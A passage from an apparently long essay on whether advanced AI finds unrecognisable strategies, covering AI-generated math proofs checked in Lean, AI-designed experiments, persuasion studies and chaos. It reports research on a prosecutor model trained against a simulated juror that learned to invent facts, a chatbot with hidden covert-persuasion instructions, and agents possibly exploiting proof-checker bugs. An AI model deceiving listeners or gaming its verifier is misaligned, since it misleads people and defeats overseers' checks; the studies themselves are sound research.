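- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can check those three results in a few minutes. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case remains open.

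Nobody had foreseen this formula, but in 2017 someone commented on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate" could simply write down a counterexample. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes the comment.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for being hard may lead experts and students to spend less time on it. He expects language models to find easy solutions to more supposedly hard problems. Carlini and colleagues made a similar guess about why simple flaws survive in important software. The prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, so a neglected problem can suddenly get a lot of attention.

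In a less famous example, Nill and two co-authors used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to answer a question about shapes whose corners lie on a grid (Nill 2026, *A very ample lattice polytope with a non-unimodal h∗-vector*). The answer was the product of a shape with itself. The shape belonged to a family that other mathematicians had already constructed, so specialists could have tried the product at any time.

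### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that month that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the success rate was about 9%. Someone who predicted failure on every problem would have been right about 90% of the time but would have missed all 372 results.

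About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had code. This is weak evidence that the code helped, because more than half of all the papers had no code.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what such code does and doesn't guarantee. Of 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. As of mid-November, nobody had run all the remaining checks on many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to think they would fail.

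### Surprise at the result and surprise at the method

Mathematicians may be surprised by the fact that someone has solved a problem, by the answer, or by the argument. Only surprise at the argument concerns strategy, and it doesn't always accompany the other two.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a good example. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether one can always get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit. This left open the weaker, polynomial version of the conjecture, that the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in n and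 d. The question matters because the simplex method, a standard way to plan things like delivery schedules, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in large collections of sets. Gil Kalai, who had led open online collaborations on both problems, calls the Hirsch result major progress in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

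The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the solution had felt inevitable, given how AI companies were working through the field. The answer could not have shocked her colleagues as a group, since some expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Huiberts did call the result "remarkably strong". It shows that getting from one corner of a polytope to another can still take more than any polynomial number of steps, even if each step may jump between any two corners of the same face, for faces whose dimension grows slowly with the size of the polytope.

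An AI told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could find such a polytope by generating candidates and measuring them, though one might find the three polynomials in Alpöge's post that way. A searcher has to generate arguments instead, and so needs a way to check them. Huiberts had not read the argument for this result, but believed it because it came with Lean code.

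The answer to the unit distance problem was itself surprising. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangements were square grids of a suitable spacing, in which the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Most specialists believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. For large enough n, this exceeds the number in any square grid by a factor that grows with n.

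Specialists understood the method almost at once. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it "clever" and "elegant". Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A mathematician quoted by The Decoder said that constructions from number theory had more to contribute to such questions "than we suspected", and expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in geometry. The strategy was unforeseen because it used known mathematics where experts did not expect it, but they could still recognise and explain it.

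### How a checker can be wrong

Lean can check whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement is the one the author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody will manage to prove this version. An error that makes a hard statement trivial is more dangerous, because the proof will then go through.

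An expert can spot the mistake in two lines of code, but some formal statements depend on thousands of lines. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

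A sound formal proof may also fail to support the written argument published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Someone who read the written proof to learn why the result holds could therefore be studying an argument that nobody had checked.

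The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for changing whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a different bug in each. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

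If two checkers each wrongly passed 1% of failures and their mistakes were independent, only 0.01% of failures would get past both, and the share of accepted ideas that work would rise from 1% to 50%. But a clever enough searcher can look for a false proof that exploits weaknesses in both checkers, and then their mistakes are no longer independent. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error of this kind after a proof assistant's kernel had missed it. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that an up-to-date version of the checker Nanoda would have kept users safe. Both points are fair, but an extra checker protects less against a searcher that looks for bugs than against ordinary mistakes.

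In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and as they wrote longer Lean proofs, some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical and writes that he has not yet seen an agent try it unprompted. But people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, so he supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language, and an error would now probably have to get past both.

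### Experiments designed by computer

Physicists can check some experimental designs by simulation. A protein is too complicated for exact calculation, but a computer can work out exactly what an ideal arrangement of mirrors, crystals and beam splitters will do to a few photons, the particles of light. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna published Melvin, a program that searches for such arrangements:

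1. It picks components from a toolbox and arranges them at random.
2. It calculates the quantum state of the photons that come out.
3. It checks whether this state has the properties the physicists asked for.
4. If so, it removes any components that make no difference and reports the design. It can also add the design to its toolbox as a single component.

The physicists had failed to find a way to entangle three photons so that each could take three values instead of the usual two. Entangled particles have linked properties that nobody can describe one particle at a time. Melvin found a design, and members of the group built the experiment and published the result in 2018.

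Another of Melvin's designs looked so implausible that Krenn first suspected a bug. Dharna and colleagues cite this line of work as an example of experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. The design used crystals that occasionally turn a laser photon into a pair of new ones. Melvin had lined up several crystals so that a photon from one would leave along the same path as a photon from another. It is then impossible to tell which crystal produced the photon, and quantum mechanics combines the possibilities into one entangled state. Physicists in Rochester, New York, had used a simple version of this arrangement in 1991, but Krenn's group had not thought to build complicated states with it.

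The design had looked like a software error, but by 2017 Krenn and colleagues understood the idea behind it well enough to turn it into a general method that people can use with pencil and paper. The designer draws a dot for each path and a line for each crystal, joining the two paths its photons take. Every path receives one photon if the lines for the crystals that emit photons pair up all the dots. Four dots, a, b, c and d, can pair up in three ways: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. Six crystals, one for each pair, can therefore entangle four photons in a state that combines three possibilities.

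In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and the LIGO detectors find them by comparing laser beams sent along two arms, each four kilometres long. The researchers' program started with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, and adjusted the settings to make the simulated detector more sensitive. They published 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed the best existing plans. The best would let a detector observe certain events in up to 50 times the volume of space, or up to about 3.7 times as far away.

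One design from the project sent light around an extra ring, about three kilometres long, before it reached the sensor. Adhikari said that the team took months to understand it, and that he would have called it ridiculous if a student had suggested it. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but that nobody had tried. The researchers have explained some of the other designs and published the whole collection so that others can study the rest.

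The evidence for these detectors is weaker than for Melvin's experiments. Nobody has built one, and a simulator can get the physics wrong, as Karl Sims's did. Krenn and colleagues imposed realistic limits on quantities such as laser power, which makes a gross error less likely, but a full-size detector would be expensive to test.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that certain zeros of a function related to the prime numbers all lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any given value stays close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

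The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times as many as Mathlib. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" and that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

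Volunteers verified the code within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
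4. Several kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche and its translation.

These checks address the misstated theorem and the kernel bug, so mathematicians have very good reason to believe the result. Ordinary reading gives much less assurance. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had been reading the draft for months, but according to Torres, several people used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

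Alpöge's proof comes closer to an unrecognised strategy than anything else in recent mathematics. Experts in the field could not make sense of the short note he had posted outlining the argument. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Without the checker, this expert would have dismissed a correct proof. But the expert was judging a brief outline of an enormous argument, and a better outline might have seemed more sensible.

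The argument's ingredients are more familiar than the outline suggests. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a network of deep connections between number theory and other fields. Claude also had months of expert guidance from Alpöge, which Quanta contrasts with OpenAI's single prompts. However, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

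Specialists can confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, just as a chess player can confirm that each move in a 549-move win is legal, but they can't yet say why the whole argument works. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. A kernel can't speed this up, because it gives the same result for a beautiful proof and an ugly one. It also doesn't identify what is important. In December 2026, the Bulgarian news report *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика*, from Fakti.bg, described how researchers had found what is probably a major result about the limits of computer circuits inside an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. OpenAI had not listed it as a separate discovery.

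Explanations sometimes come quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely relied on, says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler disproof appeared a month later.

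## Slow and noisy feedback in persuasion

A persuader has to try an argument on people to learn whether it will change their minds, because no program can settle that the way Lean can settle whether a proof is valid. The feedback is slow because people take time to read and reply, and noisy because they differ from one another and also change their minds for unrelated reasons.

Human psychology is also the standard example of a domain where a stronger mind might use strategies we would not recognise, because we understand it only partly. If so, a mind that understood people better than we do should find ways of persuading them that would look useless to us. AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations, so we can study how they do it.

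### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

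| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they used a tool that let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. It also showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place.

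After eight hours with this tool, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The gap narrowed more than the table shows, because the last row uses only the AI's results from the coaching experiment. On the same basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and taken less than a second.

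### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it gave people more information. They used software to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

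This is good evidence, but it does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and the restriction changed the length and speed of the AI's responses along with its claims. The data also fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Accuracy seems to have mattered little. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

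The AI therefore got superhuman results from a familiar strategy. Debaters have always tried to produce relevant facts quickly, and anyone reading the AI's replies can see that it is doing the same. Researchers had predicted both the strategy and its success. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggested that AI could surpass elite human persuaders because it can generate so much information almost instantly. In chess, by contrast, observers can often predict that a stronger player will win but not how.

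### A strategy chosen in advance

The 2026 experiments could not have revealed much about unfamiliar strategies, because the researchers told the AI which strategy to use. In the three opinion experiments, they told it to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 2025 study. These instructions would have discouraged it from looking for a stranger strategy that might have worked better. They may also have handicapped the restricted AI, since a strategy that depends on many facts is probably not the best for 50-word messages.

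The 2025 study compared a wider range of approaches. The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, randomly assigning each conversation one of eight prompts. Telling the model to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from research on human persuaders did worse than the simple prompt: moral reframing, which presents a proposal in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

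The simple prompt let the models choose any strategy, and they did worse than when people chose one for them. This suggests they had no better strategy ready to use. But they had no chance to try strategies and learn from the results, which is how AlphaGo Zero found its new openings.

### Training on feedback

The 2025 study also trained models to be more persuasive, using two methods. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which gained 0.26 points, a difference that chance could explain. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor chose one. This gained 2.32 points for models with openly available weights, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. A small model that anyone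 could run rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model.

Choosing replies this way also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, but the extra claims may explain only a small part of this gain. When the researchers compared the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims would account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may have been higher for these models, and the predictor may have chosen more relevant claims or clearer wording. Some of the gain may also have come from something nobody has identified.

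This search was still narrow because the predictor could only select from replies that the model was already likely to write. It could not find a strategy that the model would never produce.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a simulated listener, which allowed a freer search. Small language models acted as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another language model as the juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. One prosecutor at first raised a sceptical juror's estimated probability of conviction by 49 percentage points, and by 86 points after training. Over the same period, the number of facts it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six.

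The search found lying, which doesn't depend on any new discovery about psychology. However, a simulated juror is an imperfect checker, so training against it may find weaknesses that people don't share. Wei and colleagues also looked only for 42 strategies on a fixed list, so they could not have noticed any others.

The same limit applies to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit of models that had no instructions to persuade. The audit used a list of 40 techniques to label simulated conversations about everyday questions. The models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies, compared with 23% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. People used negative emotions and personal experience more. The models' habits look familiar here too, but labels from a set list could hardly have revealed unfamiliar techniques.

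### Opinions and actions

A persuader also has to decide what to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. They tested eight strategies, which raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The information strategy changed opinions the most but got the fewest signatures. A combination of all the strategies got the most signatures.

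Across the eight strategies, effects on opinions and effects on signatures had a correlation of only 0.18. Eight points are too few to rule out a stronger relationship, but an earlier experiment with 15 conditions found a correlation of 0.05. A system that learnt from opinion ratings could therefore become very good at changing opinions without getting much better at prompting action. Anyone searching for strategies runs this risk, because ratings are easy to collect.

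The researchers therefore changed the AI's instructions for the fourth experiment comparing it with human experts, which measured donations. They told it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well for petitions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is a large difference, although the sums were small. The researchers did not test a slower AI with shorter messages in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the AI's lead here also came from writing more.

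Most of these effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on donations. Someone who wanted to learn how to change opinions permanently would have to wait most of a year for each result.

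### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue briefly against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

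The open conversation changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments changed it by about 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments had an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even on people who received them. The arguments were brief, and users who received more of them did not change their minds more.

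The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open one. Users with the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

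The experiment is strong evidence that this method is weak in ordinary use. It provides much less evidence about what a cleverer persuader could do, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade.

It also shows that such a persuader would learn little along the way. Seven surveys during the eight weeks, each with more than 2,300 respondents, detected no effect. The final survey, with 2,566 respondents, barely detected one. Testing whether another covert method was twice as effective would require another experiment of about the same size and length.

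### What experience can teach a persuader

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers on opposite sides of a debate about expert intuition, with Kahneman mostly studying its failures and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they explain that they eventually agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

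An experienced fire commander meets both conditions, because buildings show signs before they collapse and the commander soon sees whether the signs were right, but someone who picks individual shares meets neither. Kahneman and Klein count even poker, where outcomes are uncertain, as regular, because better decisions reliably win more over time. They also warn that people can learn the wrong lesson from some environments. One early 20th-century doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

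Human persuaders get poor feedback. A canvasser knows at once whether someone donates, but not whether that person would have donated anyway. Approaching people who already agree can make a canvasser seem persuasive. A debater learns what the judges thought, which may have little to do with what changes a stranger's mind. A campaign gets one election result, with many possible causes. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did no better than the tournament's top performers. This is consistent with practice teaching little without good feedback, although text chat was also not the canvassers' usual medium.

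Persuasion may not be very regular either. In tests of 617 political advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 American elections, features associated with success in one election were often not associated with it in the next.

Experts' forecasts are consistent with this. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages. The professionals did barely better than chance, and no better than the public. Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and professionals predicted the effects of messages about face masks more accurately than other people did, though every group overestimated the effects.

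A learning system has several advantages here. It can hold thousands of conversations at once, choose its approach at random to make fair comparisons, and record every result. Suppose that people's ratings vary by about 20 points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the persuader's strategy, which is roughly what the margins of error in the 2026 experiments imply. For a difference of d points between two strategies to equal two standard errors, a persuader needs about

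n = 8 × 20² / d²

conversations with each strategy. A difference of one point takes 3,200 conversations per strategy. At 14 minutes each, the 6,400 conversations would keep one person busy full time for about 37 weeks. A program that could talk to 1,000 people at a time would need about an hour and a half.

The program still can't hurry the people it talks to, or learn sooner whether an effect will last. In Go, a program can generate its own feedback by playing on an exact copy of the game, but nobody has an exact copy of a human listener. More data also can't make an irregular domain predictable. Kahneman and Klein also note that where cues are weak, algorithms beat people mainly by using the cues consistently, and that the algorithms' accuracy remains limited.

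### Why no unrecognisable strategy has appeared

None of these experiments found a strategy that experts would dismiss on paper but that worked extremely well in practice. Perhaps no such strategy exists. People have tried to persuade one another for thousands of years, often with high stakes, and would probably have found any simple, powerful trick by now. Kahneman and Klein similarly say that people normally find simple, reliable cues if they get enough experience and prompt feedback. People may also be hard to persuade because they have other information, existing loyalties and a reason to distrust strangers.

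Some measurements support this view. The eight petition strategies had broadly similar effects. The 2025 study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points, and that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical combination. Even Cicero, the Diplomacy program, probably learnt its disarming apologies from human players.

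The other possibility is that powerful strategies exist but nobody has found them, because feedback is slow and noisy and the searches have been small. Noise alone is a poor explanation for missing a very powerful strategy. By the formula above, one that beat the usual approach by 20 points would stand out after about eight conversations using each. The small searches are a more serious problem, because a strategy can't stand out until someone tries it. Besides the eight named strategies, the petition researchers tested 200 randomly generated prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 led to a powerful strategy, a sample of 200 would have a 2% chance of including such a prompt.

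Noise matters more if a strategy has several parts that work only in combination. A system that learns by small improvements needs each step to help a little, and detecting a one-point difference between steps takes thousands of conversations. If the early steps make the system less persuasive, and it follows immediate results, it will abandon the strategy, like the people in Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle who avoided the best path because of its early losses.

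Many people have looked for simple, powerful tricks for persuading strangers about politics in short text conversations, so the lack of them probably reflects a real limit. The evidence for a limit is much weaker for strategies that are complicated or need a long relationship. The longest experiment lasted eight weeks and used one mild method.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could learn more without developing ways to manipulate people. Each time a stronger model appears, they could repeat the test that held AI to human length and speed, and let the model choose its own approach. They would use volunteers, harmless topics and true claims. If persuasion has no powerful hidden strategies, successive models should stay close to the best human persuaders. If a newer model pulled ahead without making more claims, the amount of information it gave couldn't explain its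 lead.

Existing records could provide a similar test. Researchers could look for models that persuade people much more than their number of claims would predict, then check whether the difference appears again with new participants. If it does, it would identify models to examine for unrecognisable strategies, though these models might just be choosing better facts.

A blind test like the one described earlier could measure recognition directly by having experts read completed conversations and predict how much each had changed someone's opinion. Low scores alone would prove little, because the professionals in Broockman and colleagues' study did badly even with ordinary campaign messages. It would be more informative if experts underestimated the AI's most effective conversations by much more than equally effective human ones.

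## Chaos and chance as limits on skill

A persuader with slow and noisy feedback may miss a better strategy, but in other domains there may be little improvement to find. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why a stronger mind might do hardly any better than people. The first is that a task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe and perhaps top-level chess, where a careful player can hold a draw. The second is that a task can be so hard that no mind does it well.

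The main example of a hard task is forecasting a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially with time. Weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place are more accurate. Chance, by contrast, can hide a real advantage in skill without removing it.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast an error grows in a simplified game. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is at least L. Two launches in the same direction differ only by a tiny sideways distance, db₀.

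1. A ball that arrives a distance b off centre hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db₀ / (R cos θ), which is at least db₀ / R.
2. Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of 2dθ.
3. The balls travel at least L before they reach another disk, and by then they are at least 2L dθ apart.
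4. One bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, and N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)^N.

With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error of 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it.

Better instruments help only a little. Each fivefold gain in precision adds one more bounce, so a player who improved from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of ten million, would gain only ten bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows much finer precision than that for an object as heavy as a pinball, so Heninger is too strict in citing it to treat the atom as a fundamental limit. The LIGO detectors register mirror movements about a billion times smaller than an atom, but even a further billionfold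 improvement would add only 13 bounces.

Some features of a chaotic system can stay predictable. We can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next June, but we know from past records how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson add that a stronger mind might find statistical patterns we have missed, though it could not recover the details lost to chaos. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but it is not yet clear how much this affects a person's behavior.

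### Steering instead of forecasting

People get very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They mostly keep it away from the part of the board where its motion is chaotic. He thinks this supports his argument because the players improve by avoiding what they cannot predict. His critics instead conclude that if a player can score almost without limit by staying in the predictable region, the 12-bounce limit is weak evidence of how good a player can become.

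An agent that can act during the game may not need to avoid the chaos either. Suppose it could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and nudge the ball back on course. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the agent would measure again. The agent could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, even though it could never forecast the ball's path more than a few bounces ahead.

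The agent is then limited by how much it can observe and how quickly it can respond. The data-rate theorem from control theory implies that the agent needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the ball per bounce to offset the fivefold growth in error. A ball moving at one metre per second crosses the 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second, so a simple controller with fast reactions would beat a more intelligent one with slow reactions.

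Chaos can even help an agent, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later. NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind. Flight controllers later steered it past the Moon five times, using small amounts of fuel to make large changes in its path, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. A planner who saw chaotic motion only as an obstacle would probably not have thought of that route.

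Being able to control a chaotic system removes only part of Heninger's limit. In his simplified game, nobody may touch the ball after the launch, so no player can plan beyond about a dozen bounces. A player could break the rules and use a magnet, but many real actions also can't be corrected once taken, such as publishing a secret or releasing an insect into a new habitat. If an agent loses contact with a chaotic system it has been steering, the system soon drifts off course.

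An observer could easily predict the steered ball's path but not the individual nudges, because each nudge depends on a tiny error that only the agent has measured. This is Vingean uncertainty, even though the agent's method is unsurprising and simple enough to explain in a sentence.

### How many rounds it takes for skill to show

Chance needs a separate calculation. Suppose one player has an average advantage of d per round over another, and luck varies the result of each round by s (one standard deviation). After n independent rounds the expected lead is nd, while luck has grown only to s√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The two are equal when

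n = (s/d)²

With d = 0.05 and s = 1, that takes 400 rounds.

| Rounds | Expected lead | Typical size of luck | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 98% |

The better player is almost always ahead after 1,600 rounds, so skill matters in this game, but it gives a planner with only one attempt barely better than even odds of winning.

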